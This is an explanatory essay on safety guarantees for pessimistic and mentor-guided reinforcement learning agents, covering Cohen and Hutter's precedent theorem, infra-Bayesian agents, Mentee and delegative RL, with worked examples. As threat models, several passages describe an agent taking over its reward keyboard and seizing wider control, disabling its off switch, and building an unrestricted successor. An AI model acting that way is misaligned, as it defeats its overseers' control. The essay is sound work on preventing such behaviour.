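Many decision rules avoid risk, and they can lead to different choices at the same footbridge. One familiar rule subtracts a penalty for variance from a policy's average value. The bold policy's value has a variance of about 0.038 across the three worlds, so a penalty of ten times the variance lowers its score from 0.855 to 0.47. The robot then takes the detour, as it does under pessimism with β = 0.96.

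Now suppose the robot can take the detour and also collect a bonus if the bridge turns out to be rotten. This policy is worth 0.5 if the bridge is steel or sound timber and 1 if it is rotten. It is never worse than the plain detour, yet the variance penalty lowers its score to 0.41, so the variance-averse robot rejects the bonus. The pessimistic robot does not penalize the bonus. It ranks the two policies equally because the lowest value of each is 0.5.

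The pessimistic robot can be less careful than the variance-averse one about risks it understands. Suppose that in every world-model the bridge is sound, but a gust of wind has a 5% chance of blowing the robot into the river on its first crossing. The bold policy then has a value of 0.855 in every world, so the robot crosses at any β. Cohen and Hutter's rule averages over chance events within a world and takes the minimum only across worlds, so it makes the agent cautious about what it doesn't know but not about known odds.

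A hard constraint requires the designers to define the outcome they forbid. The pessimistic agent doesn't need this definition, but no outcome is absolutely forbidden to it either. The agent will take an action if enough evidence indicates that the action is safe.

Designers might also give avoiding catastrophe lexical priority in the agent's utility, meaning that the agent must avoid catastrophe however many violations of other requirements this causes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes this kind of priority for commands to shut down. The utility becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and the agent compares later numbers only when all the earlier ones are equal.

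Absolute priority causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that gives absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. An extra risk of one in a billion would outweigh any benefit. They think absolute priority suits shutdown commands better, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. The pessimistic agent measures all value on one scale from 0 to 1, so a very small known risk has a very small effect.

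Worst-case planning is much older than Cohen and Hutter's agent. In 1994, Matthias Heger described a method for a known MDP that values an action by the worst return it could produce. This method would give the windy bridge a value of 0 because of the 5% chance of a fall. According to Cohen and Hutter, Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good in practice. Gaskett tried a milder version, in which the agent assumes that it will take the worst available action with some probability at each future step.

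Robust MDPs, which take the worst case over a range of transition probabilities, are closer to Cohen and Hutter's approach. But they need a fairly accurate estimate for every state, whereas the pessimistic agent's prior contains models of situations nobody has encountered.

It also matters when a planner takes the minimum over possible worlds. Suppose a plan earns 1 and then 0 in one world, and 0 and then 1 in another. Its total is 1 in either world, but a planner that picks the worst world again at each step would expect 0 both times, as if the world could change halfway through. The definition of the pessimistic agent uses one world for the whole plan. The approximate algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix takes a new minimum at each step, so it can be more pessimistic than the agent it approximates.

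The pessimistic agent reverses the approach of an earlier optimistic one. Peter Sunehag and Hutter designed an agent that considers a finite set of world-models and picks the policy with the highest value in the *best* of them. This agent explores because it treats anything unknown as potentially very rewarding. In Heaven or Hell, it would press a button at once. Cohen and Hutter replaced the maximum over worlds with a minimum and chose the set by posterior probability, so their agent avoids novelty.

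### When the true world is not in the model class

Pessimism about a set of world-models protects the agent only from dangers that appear in at least one of those models, whatever the value of β. One answer is to use an enormous model class, as Cohen and Hutter do. Another is infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy described it as a theory for cases in which one cannot assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

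An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify that at least 99% of unloaded crossings succeed, without describing planks or ice. Many complete world-models are consistent with this hypothesis, and the agent plans for the worst of them. The agent can still assign ordinary probabilities to several such hypotheses, so it does not treat every conceivable disaster as imminent.

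*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a class of problems with hypotheses of this kind. In each state, a hypothesis recommends one action and sets a minimum for the expected value of the next reward plus a score for the next state. It makes no prediction about the other actions. Such a hypothesis can be true and useful even if the agent could never describe the whole environment.

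Aryal and colleagues illustrate the decision rule with two levers. Lever 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change at every step in ways unknown to the agent. An infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2, which guarantees an average payout rate of at least 0.4. It does so even if lever 1 has been paying better, because an adversary might be using those payouts to lure it away from lever 2.

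The two approaches also differ in how an agent updates its plans. In a variant of Heaven or Hell, the agent watches a fair coin toss before it presses a button. It plans to press A after heads and B after tails, which gives an expected value of 0.5 in either world. When the coin lands heads, the pessimistic agent recalculates from the present. If both worlds are still in its set, pressing A has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent drops the plan and asks its mentor.

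An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of what its plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. If A is good, pressing A now contributes 0.5 × 1, and the tails branch would have contributed nothing. If B is good, pressing A contributes nothing, but the tails branch would have contributed 0.5 × 1. The total is 0.5 in both worlds, whereas pressing B would total 0 in the world where A is good. The agent therefore presses A, as it planned. This keeps its decisions consistent over time but doesn't make it cautious, because it ends up in Hell half the time.

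Aryal and colleagues tested the rule on a choice between two levers. One lever gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent did not know which was which. In a risky world, the better lever could also give a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which lever was better, but assumed the worst about whether the world was risky.

When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior both had a catastrophe rate of 4%. A Bayesian agent whose prior gave risky worlds a probability of only 1% had a rate of 65%. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but it pulled the worse lever 99 times, so its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

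In the experiment, worst-case planning helped when the prior was badly wrong and hurt when there was little danger. The experiment did not test the case for which Kosoy and Appel developed the theory, because the agents' hypotheses included both the safe and the risky worlds, and it also had no mentor.

Even AIXI, which seems only to average over its world-models, can be read as a worst-case planner in one respect. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall in those models' probabilities as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret it as ignorance about what happens next. They proved that if rewards are never negative and can be 0, AIXI's usual value equals the lowest expected reward over all the ways of filling in the missing probability. The worst case is a reward of 0 from then on, which has the same effect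 on the total as death.

The two interpretations can favor different actions when 0 is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but carries a 50% chance each time that the model stops making predictions. The weight of a reward halves at every step, starting from 1/2. If stopping means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If stopping means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice. A worst-case planner's caution therefore depends on the worst outcome it considers possible. Wyeth and Hutter add that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, since one could also look for a principled way to distribute it.

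### Taking control of the reward

Cohen and Hutter suggest, informally, that pessimism might also discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward, known as wireheading. Suppose people in an office watch the agent and type in its scores. The agent's experience would fit at least two kinds of world-model, one in which the reward is whatever number somebody enters at the keyboard and another in which it is how satisfied the people are. The two models make the same predictions as long as the agent leaves the keyboard alone and the people type accurately.

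According to the keyboard model, the best plan is to take over the keyboard and enter the maximum score forever. People would try to stop the agent, so it might have to take control of much else to keep the keyboard secure. A Bayes-optimal agent could gain by experimenting with the keyboard to find out which model is true. A sufficiently pessimistic agent has both models in its set, so the value it assigns to a takeover can be no higher than the value under the satisfaction model.

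For example, suppose the keyboard model has probability 0.8 and the satisfaction model 0.2. A takeover is worth 1 in the first and 0.05 in the second, while honest work is worth 0.7 in both. The average value of a takeover is 0.81, so a Bayes-optimal agent with only these two options takes over. At β = 0.9 both models are in the set, so the pessimistic value of a takeover is 0.05 and the pessimistic agent keeps doing honest work.

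Cohen and Hutter warn against relying on this. They describe the worrying argument and the reassuring one as equally informal, and recommend taking the first more seriously and demanding more rigour from the second. They write, "we do not claim to have settled this matter".

The reassurance could fail if somebody is pleased with the agent but mistypes its score. Suppose the keyboard model made the mistyped score ten times as probable as the satisfaction model did. The odds in favour of the keyboard model then rise from 4:1 to 40:1, which gives it a probability of about 0.976. At β = 0.9, it is now the only model in the set, and the agent's best plan is to take over the keyboard. A model in which reward follows satisfaction except for occasional typing errors would also explain the score, but it prevents this only if it is probable enough to enter the set.

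## When an agent can be trusted not to cause what has never happened

An agent that matches its mentor in the long run can still do terrible damage along the way. Cohen and Hutter therefore proved a separate safety result, the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Roughly, if something has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the one to cause it, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

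### Events and precedents

In this theorem, an event E is a set of finite histories, each ending in an action. E happens at step t if the history before step t, together with the action at step t, is in the set. E has happened by step t if it happened at step t or earlier. E is unprecedented until it happens.

For example, E might be "the robot drives onto the footbridge with a full load". The set then contains every history that shows a fully loaded robot at the edge of the bridge and ends with the action "forward".

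An event of this kind is complete as soon as the agent acts, before the environment responds. "The bridge collapses" doesn't qualify, because the collapse first appears in the next observation. "The robot acts after its camera has shown a collapse" qualifies but is little use, because by then the bridge has fallen and any action completes the event. E can help prevent a disaster only if the dangerous action itself completes it. In a post introducing Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen suggests the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead", which refers to a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

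### What the theorem guarantees

Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a copy of it in which every reward is 0 from the moment E happens. If the conditions below hold, the probability that the agent never itself takes the action that first makes E happen is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here β is the pessimism level, w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment, and c_E is the ratio of the copy's prior probability to the true environment's, so c_E × w(μ) is the prior probability of the copy. The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, however long.

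Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 0.4 and c_E is 1/8, so the copy has a prior probability of 0.05. The guaranteed probability is then only 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2 at β = 0.96, but it rises to 0.99 at β = 0.9995.

The theorem applies to E only if a program can decide quickly enough whether a history belongs to it. Cohen and Hutter choose limits on running time and memory, and their model class contains every world-model that a program can run within them. The copy has to check for E at every step, so each check can use at most about 1/t of the total running time allowed by step t. For example, a check that takes t² operations at step t takes about 334 million operations over the first 1,000 steps, which is within a total limit of t³, or a billion. If the limits allow any polynomial running time, any polynomial-time check is fast enough.

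Designers therefore don't have to describe the disaster. They choose the computational limits, and the class then contains a zero-reward copy for every event that a program can check within those limits, including events nobody has imagined. As Cohen puts it, designers need only an upper bound on the computational complexity of the bad outcome.

However, a limit on running time ensures only that the copy's prior probability is above zero. To choose β for a given failure rate, designers also need to know roughly how small that probability could be. The class contains infinitely many events, and their values of c_E get arbitrarily close to zero, so no β below 1 gives a useful guarantee for all of them. Cohen acknowledges that β has to be higher for less simple events. With a prior that halves a world-model's weight for each extra bit of program, c_E is at least 2⁻¹⁰ if adding the check lengthens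 the program by at most 10 bits. Designers therefore have to estimate the length of the shortest check, although they don't have to write it.

### How the proof works

Until E happens, the true environment and its copy give the same probability to every observation and reward. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same numbers, and the copy's posterior probability stays exactly c_E times the true environment's. Cohen and Hutter use this to make an agent cautious, while Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors use the same device to make one foolish. Those priors include a world that punishes one kind of behaviour forever, which an agent that avoids that behaviour can never rule out.

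The worlds the agent plans for have a total probability above β, which leaves less than 1 − β for the others, so a copy with probability greater than 1 − β must be among them. Any plan whose next action completes E earns nothing in the copy, so its pessimistic value is 0. If another plan has a pessimistic value above 0, the agent prefers it. If no plan does, the agent asks its mentor. In both cases, the agent doesn't complete E itself.

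This part of the argument holds even if the real rewards are sometimes 0. Cohen points out that violating the assumption that rewards are positive would undermine only the performance results.

The copy might still drop out of the set, but only if the true environment's probability falls to (1 − β)/c_E or lower, because the copy's probability is a fixed fraction of the true environment's. An unlucky run of observations could lower it that far, for example if a sturdy bridge creaked on ten crossings in a row.

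Cohen and Hutter bound the chance of such bad luck using the inverse of the true environment's posterior probability, 1/w(μ | h). This inverse is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next step equals its present value. Suppose the footbridge is in fact sound and the robot gives "sound" a probability of 0.9, so the inverse is 1.111. With probability 0.2 the robot hears a creak, and the inverse rises to 1/0.75 = 1.333. With probability 0.8 it hears nothing, and the inverse falls to 1/0.947 = 1.056. The average is 0.2 × 1.333 + 0.8 × 1.056 ≈ 1.111, its starting value.

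By Doob's inequality, a martingale that is never negative has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. Cohen and Hutter explain this with a share whose price is a martingale. If the price reached c times its starting value more often than this, an investor could profit on average by buying the share and selling it only after such a rise, which is impossible in a fair game. The robot's probability for "sound" therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling from 0.9 to 0.009.

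The copy drops out only if the true environment's probability shrinks by a factor of at least c_E × w(μ)/(1 − β). The chance of this ever happening is at most (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ)), which is the failure probability in the theorem.

Doob's inequality applies whatever policy chooses the actions, so the agent can't raise this probability through its choice of actions. The proof also covers many disasters at once. If the true environment's probability never falls too low for an event with c_E = 2⁻¹⁰, it never falls too low for any event whose c_E is at least that large. So designers don't need to add up a separate failure probability for each of the thousands of disasters they haven't listed.

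### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. They need 1 − β to be at most a hundredth of the copy's prior probability:

| Prior probability of the true environment | c_E | Prior probability of the copy | Largest 1 − β for a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.5 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻²¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

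In the first row, the agent may ignore only nine parts in a trillion of its posterior probability. Thirty bits is also fairly short for a program that describes the real world and checks for a disaster.

Cohen and Hutter suggest reducing this drawback by letting the mentor choose every action for a while at the start. The agent's posterior at the end of this period becomes its new prior, which may give the true environment a much higher probability. If each observation halved the odds against the true environment, 20 observations would raise its probability from 2⁻²⁰ to about 0.5. This increase is the difference between the first two rows of the table, and it makes the permitted 1 − β about half a million times larger.

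This remedy has limits. The mentor's experience counts against rival world-models that predict it badly, but not against rivals that differ from the truth only in what would happen after an action the mentor never takes. Those rivals may prevent the true environment from ever reaching a probability of 0.5. Safe experience can't increase c_E either, because the copy behaves exactly like the true environment until E happens. Since nobody knows which world-model is true, designers can't use its probability to check whether β is high enough.

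Ebtekar and Cohen removed the dependence on the true environment's probability in their later agent, whose world-models allow rewards as low as −L. For every program that describes a world, their model class contains a second program that runs the first and gives a reward of −L forever once a chosen check succeeds. The 2020 proof uses only the zero-reward copy of the true world, whereas Ebtekar and Cohen add up the weight of all these modified worlds and show that their share of the posterior has a minimum that doesn't depend on which world is real.

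If L is at least 2 to the power K(E) + C, the agent's own reward-maximising policy provably never makes an event E happen before a mentor does. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that decides whether E has just happened, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on E. This guarantee holds with certainty. But the required L doubles with every extra bit needed to describe the event, and designers would need to know C to choose L.

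### Testing the conditions

Realisability matters because the proof compares the copy with the true environment. If the true environment isn't in the model class, its copy may not be either, and the bound no longer applies. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid E, though it still might, because its set could contain a zero-reward copy of a false but fairly accurate world-model. Relaxing the time and memory limits makes the class more likely to contain the true environment, but requires even more computation. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety proof is less demanding here, because it never uses the true environment's probability.

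The class must also be closed under the zero-reward construction, so that for every world-model it contains, it also contains that model's copy for each event that matters. Cohen and Hutter point out that their theorem would hold for any class with this property. Their time and memory limits are one way to get it, but a hand-written class will usually lack it. Suppose the class contains every MDP with up to 100 states and the real world needs all 100. A copy in which a certain action ends all reward needs one more state to represent what follows, so it isn't in the class.

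The guarantee covers only the agent's actions, so it prevents a disaster only if the mentor doesn't cause one. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the system is therefore safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. Cohen replied that the mentor only has to *act* safely. These requirements differ, since many people have driven safely for decades without being able to define safe driving.

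But acting safely may be harder than usual for this mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen note that a mentor inherits the results of what other policies did earlier. An agent might take a series of individually familiar actions that drive a lorry faster and faster down an icy hill, then hand over control when every available action would complete E. If the mentor then crashes, the agent has still respected precedent. A pessimistic agent has some reason to avoid this, because a plan that leads to E loses all reward after E in the copy. But reward before E still counts, so such a plan's pessimistic value can be above 0, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

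Finally, the designers have to choose β in advance. They can safely raise it later, but if they lower it because the agent asks for help too often, the original guarantee no longer holds. They could apply the theorem again from the current history, but the bound would then depend on the true environment's current probability, which they don't know.

### What a mentor would never do

Two corollaries follow from the theorem. One concerns the event that the agent takes an action to which the mentor's policy gives a probability of zero. The mentor never takes such an action, so the agent would have to be the first to do so. If a program can check for this event within the limits, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action tends to 0 as β approaches 1.

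The corollary protects people only from actions the mentor would *never* take. A tired human operator might have a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing almost any key, and the corollary doesn't cover an action with even that small a probability. Designers could apply the main theorem to a broader event, such as taking an action that the mentor takes with probability below one in a million. But the mentor will occasionally take such an action too, which sets a precedent.

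The other corollary covers events the agent might cause as a means to its goals. Cohen and Hutter call an event "possibly instrumentally useful" if the agent could complete it at some future time and still assign its plan a value above 0 at that time. They proved that, with at least the same probability as in the main theorem, no unprecedented event E that meets the conditions is useful in this sense to a pessimistic agent. In the copy, the agent may collect reward before E happens, but it collects none afterwards.

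Suppose nobody has ever disabled the robot's off switch. A reward-maximising agent might disable it to keep collecting reward. A sufficiently pessimistic agent has no such reason, because it assigns zero value to everything that happens after the switch is disabled. Cohen used this corollary against the same critic, arguing that the agent will not aim to kill everyone, whatever the mentor would do. That follows if the event is simple enough for the chosen β, but it does not rule out harm the agent might cause without aiming to.

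### Harms that have happened before

The guarantee for E ends once the mentor has made E happen. For example, a single rewarded crossing with a full load rules out the copy that predicted a reward of 0, and the agent may then cross with a load whenever its remaining world-models predict enough reward for doing so. The agent has to learn from its mentor in this way, but as a result one careless act by the mentor can permanently remove a protection.

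Some protection remains, because "E happens for the second time" is a different event and is still unprecedented. A check for it has to count, so it is slightly more complex and its copy has a lower prior probability. Ebtekar and Cohen worked out how this protection fades for their agent. It can make E happen for the nth time only if

n × log²(n + 1) > L × 2^(−K(E) − C)

where the logarithm is to base 2. If L is 1,000 times the minimum needed to prevent the first occurrence, the right-hand side is 1,000. The left-hand side first exceeds that at n = 37, so the agent's own policy can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences. For a harm that people commit every day, such as a small lie, the number of precedents is soon far too large for this to help.

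### Harms that come later

An action may cause no harm until long after the agent takes it. If E is "the robot acts while chemicals are visibly leaking into the river", then opening the wrong valve a month earlier doesn't make E happen immediately. Cohen observes that taking an action that eventually causes E with probability at least p is itself an event, and this event does happen immediately. The theorem applies to this event, provided a program can check for it within the limits.

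That condition is hard to meet, mainly because of running time. A program can check for a visible leak by looking at the latest camera image, but to check whether opening a valve gives a 10% chance of a leak within a month, it has to predict what the plant will do. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of observations over just 50 steps. The check may add little to the program's length, since the copy already contains a description of the true environment that the check can reuse. A class with strict time limits may therefore protect people from a visible leak but not from the action that leads to it.

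Ebtekar and Cohen describe a delayed harm that would be especially hard to undo. Their agent might build a successor that lacks the same restrictions. A mentor who later takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

### Harmless and necessary novelty

The zero-reward copy penalises all novelty, good or bad. For example, the mentor might flip a coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. If the longest run of heads so far is ten, an eleventh head in a row would be unprecedented, and a very short program could detect it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would therefore either play tails or ask the mentor. If it plays tails after every ten heads, it needlessly loses half a point every eleven steps.

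The loss is greater when the valuable outcome is itself new. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that if E is a superhuman achievement that none of the mentors can manage, their agent can't achieve it either. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can formally verify that those mentors are safe.

An unprecedented action might also be the only way to prevent a disaster. Suppose a building is on fire and a robot could let people out by breaking a window, which nobody has done in its history. Staying put has a value of 0.01 in every plausible world. Breaking the window has a value of 0.9 in most of them, but 0 in the copy. If the copy is in the set, the robot won't break the window on its own initiative.

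The robot may still ask for help. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that its mentor would break the window, and a 95% chance that breaking it is worth 0.9. With noise uniform between 0 and 2, the robot asks with probability 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.445 ≈ 0.34 at each step, so it will probably ask within a few steps. That is soon enough if the mentor is watching, but if the mentor is asleep or the connection has failed, the robot stays where it is. The theorem limits the disasters an agent causes but does not guarantee that it will stop any others.

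### Whether a safe agent would be useful

Shah raised the main practical objection in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. It isn't clear that any method which ignores what people value can be safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and still useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. For example, if designers set β high enough to be confident of safety, the agent may always defer to its mentor. Shah makes the same criticism of impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much, but still thinks people underrate the idea that an AI system could avoid existential catastrophe simply by not doing extreme things in new situations.

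The theorem's mechanism gives this objection some support, because even the passing of time is unprecedented. The event "the agent acts at step 300" has never happened before step 300, and at step 300 every action makes it happen. If the set includes the copy in which reward ends at that step, every plan has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent has to ask. Suppose the true environment has a probability of 0.5 throughout, and the copy in which reward ends at step t has 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)) times that probability. With 1 − β = 5 × 10⁻⁶, the agent asks at each of the first 300 or so steps. With 1 − β = 9 × 10⁻¹², it asks at each of the first 230,000. With a prior that favours short programs, it would also ask at some later steps whose numbers are easy to describe, such as a million.

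"Always" is too strong in the long run, since Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of asking tends to 0 for any β below 1. But the proof sets no deadline, and an agent that starts to act for itself only after its designers have retired is not much use to them. Ebtekar and Cohen do have a numerical limit for their own agent. The expected number of steps at which it defers because its predicted value is too low is at most

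L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ))

With L = 2³⁰, γ = 0.99 and a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰ for the true environment, the bound is about 1.5 trillion steps, or 47,000 years at one step per second. The real number could be far lower, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a very long training period.

A large L also makes the agent more sensitive to errors in its predictions. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that if a learned predictor's probabilities are off by up to b, the agent's estimate of its best plan's value can be off by up to (L + 1) × b, plus any planning error. With L = 999, an error of 0.001 in the probabilities could change whether the agent defers.

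Cohen conceded that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might not be very useful, and would need more observations before it started acting. But Cohen suspects that much lower values of β would prevent the most worrying behaviour. In the earlier keyboard example, β = 0.9 was enough to stop the agent from taking control of its reward.

This hope is reasonable, but it replaces the theorem with an informal argument. At β = 0.9, the theorem gives no guarantee unless the zero-reward copy has a prior probability above 0.1, and a prior that high is implausible for any disaster worth worrying about. Shah's objection is therefore strong against an agent with the theorem's values of β, and unresolved for one with lower values. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to find out whether designers can balance safety and performance well enough for real tasks, and that theory is needed to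 predict whether a good experimental result will generalise.

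## Asking a mentor or declining to act: rules and guarantees

The pessimistic agent asks its mentor for help when the mentor's behaviour would achieve different results in the different worlds the agent considers plausible. An agent could instead ask when it expects to learn something, when it can't rule out that an action is fatal, or when its situation looks unlike anything the mentor has dealt with. An agent without a mentor can sometimes decline to act. Researchers have proved guarantees for all of these rules, but the proofs rely on different assumptions about the mentor or the world.

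### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues proposed Mentee in the same paper as their theorem about destruction and incapacitation. Mentee has a prior over all computable environments and another over the policies its mentor might be following. When it acts for itself, it maximises expected value under its current beliefs. It leaves all exploration to the mentor.

Mentee decides when to explore by estimating information gain, which measures how far new evidence moves its beliefs. If a hypothesis has probability w before the evidence and w′ afterwards, the gain in bits is

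Σ w′ × log₂(w′ / w)

The sum runs over every pairing of a world-model with a mentor policy. Suppose the only remaining hypotheses are that a footbridge is sound and that it is rotten, and both are equally likely. Evidence that settles the question provides 1 bit of information, and evidence that raises the probability of "sound" from 0.5 to 0.75 provides about 0.19 bits.

Mentee can't know in advance what the mentor will do, so it averages the gain over its own predictions, for mentoring periods of every length. Let G(m, k) be the gain that it expected, k steps ago, from m steps of mentoring. Its probability of asking at the present step is

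Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{ 1, c × G(m, k) / m }

Here m runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and c is a constant that the designers choose. For each m, the weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1/(m(m + 1)). These totals (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) sum to 1, so the formula always gives a valid probability. The formula includes earlier estimates because Mentee can learn some facts only after several steps. If five steps of mentoring looked informative at the start, the formula still uses that estimate at the next four steps, which gives Mentee some chance of completing all five.

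Evidence of the same kind becomes less informative as it accumulates. Suppose a slot machine's lever could have any payout rate from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The first pull gives 0.28 bits of information about that rate. After 100 pulls and 50 payouts, the next pull gives 0.007 bits.

Cohen and colleagues also give Mentee a prior with finite entropy, which limits how much it can learn. The entropy, Σ w × log₂(1/w), is the average number of bits needed to identify the true hypothesis. With four equally likely worlds and two equally likely mentor policies, it is 3 bits. Mentee then expects to learn at most 3 bits in total from its mentor, so it can expect at most 30 mentoring periods that yield 0.1 bits each. The average in the true world could be higher, but it is at most 8 × 3 = 24 bits, because each pairing of world and mentor policy has a prior probability of 1/8.

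The asking probability tends to 0 because Mentee's prior has finite entropy, which limits the total information it can expect to gain. Suppose mentoring periods of some length m contributed at least x > 0 to this probability at infinitely many steps. At each of those steps, Mentee would have at least an xᵐ chance of asking for m steps in a row, and its expected information gain would be at least some fixed positive amount. Its expected total gain would then be infinite, which contradicts the limit.

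Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict the results of the mentor's policy. Like any Bayesian agent under realisability, it can also predict the results of its own policy, so it can estimate the value of each and choose its actions accordingly. Cohen and colleagues proved that, if Mentee's effective horizon is bounded, its value will eventually be no lower than the mentor's, to within any chosen margin. An agent that asked at every step would also match its mentor, but it would take up all of the mentor's time and never do better.

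### Safe exploration and unsafe exploitation

Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, because the mentor chooses every exploratory action. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee might destroy itself while exploiting if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

Suppose Mentee controls the delivery robot that gave a new footbridge a 5% chance of being rotten. Its mentor always takes the detour, so Mentee learns nothing about the bridge by watching. Crossing is still worth more on average than the detour, so when Mentee acts for itself, it crosses and accepts a 5% chance of destruction. The performance theorem holds even if the bridge collapses, because the mentor's policy is also worth nothing to a destroyed robot. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.96 would take the detour.

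Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on the 10 × 10 grid where three asymptotically optimal agents fell into traps that deducted 30 points per step. Dispensers in some cells, all at least five moves from the start, gave 1 point with probability 0.75. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee had to learn the mentor's policy as well as the grid. In each cell, the mentor could be choosing from any non-empty set of the four directions, so there were 15 possibilities per cell and 15¹⁰⁰ possible policies.

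Mentee asked its mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor and the three other agents. Its lead over the other agents mainly shows the value of a mentor who knows where the traps are, since they had none. Beating the mentor is more impressive, because Mentee had to combine what it learned on mentored steps with its own planning. It could have earned even more, but its asking probability fell slowly, and its planner took a while to return it to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

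The rewards also made Mentee unusually careful when it acted for itself. Its prior gave an unknown cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap, and the best it could find was a dispenser worth 0.75 points per step, so the risk of entering far outweighed the possible gain. With a milder penalty or a more optimistic prior, Mentee might have entered such cells by itself, so the test provides little evidence about its safety elsewhere.

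### Doing only what the mentor might do

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound that counts mistakes from the very beginning. The world is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward for each state. It has N hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the mentor behaves. Under every hypothesis, the mentor satisfies two conditions in every state:

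- The mentor takes only actions that preserve the best achievable long-run value, and so never enters a trap.
- The mentor takes an action that is best in the long run with probability greater than some fixed number q.

A mentor who finds the best action only 2% of the time can be good enough, as long as their other choices do no permanent damage.

The agent divides time into intervals and uses Thompson sampling to choose a hypothesis to plan with in each. It takes a planned action if every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking the same action in the same state. Otherwise it delegates the choice to the mentor. After each step, it updates its beliefs and permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold δ.

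As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, any action that passes the check is one the real mentor might take. The real mentor never enters a trap, so the action is safe.

Suppose a robot gives equal probability to a sound bridge, which the mentor would cross on 20% of trips, and a rotten bridge, which the mentor would never cross. The threshold δ is 0.05. The robot can take the detour without asking, because the mentor might do so in either case. Whenever it wants to cross, it delegates to the mentor. If the mentor crosses, the robot rules out the rotten bridge and can cross by itself from then on. If the mentor keeps taking the detour, the probability of "sound" falls to about 0.042 after 14 such trips. This is below δ, so the robot discards "sound" and never tries to cross again. If the bridge is sound, the chance of this happening is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4%.

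The agent delegates a limited number of times for much the same reason that Mentee does. It asks when its hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so the mentor's choice is informative, and there is only a limited amount to learn about which of N hypotheses is true. The threshold also prevents a hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion from keeping the agent asking indefinitely, but it may cause the agent to discard the true hypothesis.

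For γ close enough to 1, Kosoy proved that the regret, measured on the same 0-to-1 scale as value, is at most

C × [ N⁶ × ln N × (1/q + A) × (τ + 1) ]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here C is a constant, A is the number of actions and τ measures how bad a non-fatal mistake can be. The number of delegations is on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4), except with a probability that shrinks as γ approaches 1. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the number of steps that matter to the agent grows 10,000-fold, while the regret bound falls to a tenth and the bound on delegations grows only tenfold.

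This guarantee is stronger than Mentee's in an important respect. It compares the agent with the best possible policy, not just with the mentor, and the comparison starts before the agent has made any mistakes, so an agent that quickly fell into a trap would not satisfy it.

The theorem requires a much smaller model class than Mentee's infinite one, and going from 100 to 200 hypotheses nearly triples the regret bound. The designers must also choose γ in advance, because δ and the interval length depend on it.

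### Mentors who sometimes slip

Real mentors make mistakes. If a person chooses a fatal action once in every million requests, an agent that asks forever will almost surely fall into a trap. By this reasoning, an agent can't rely on a fallible mentor and still have sublinear regret.

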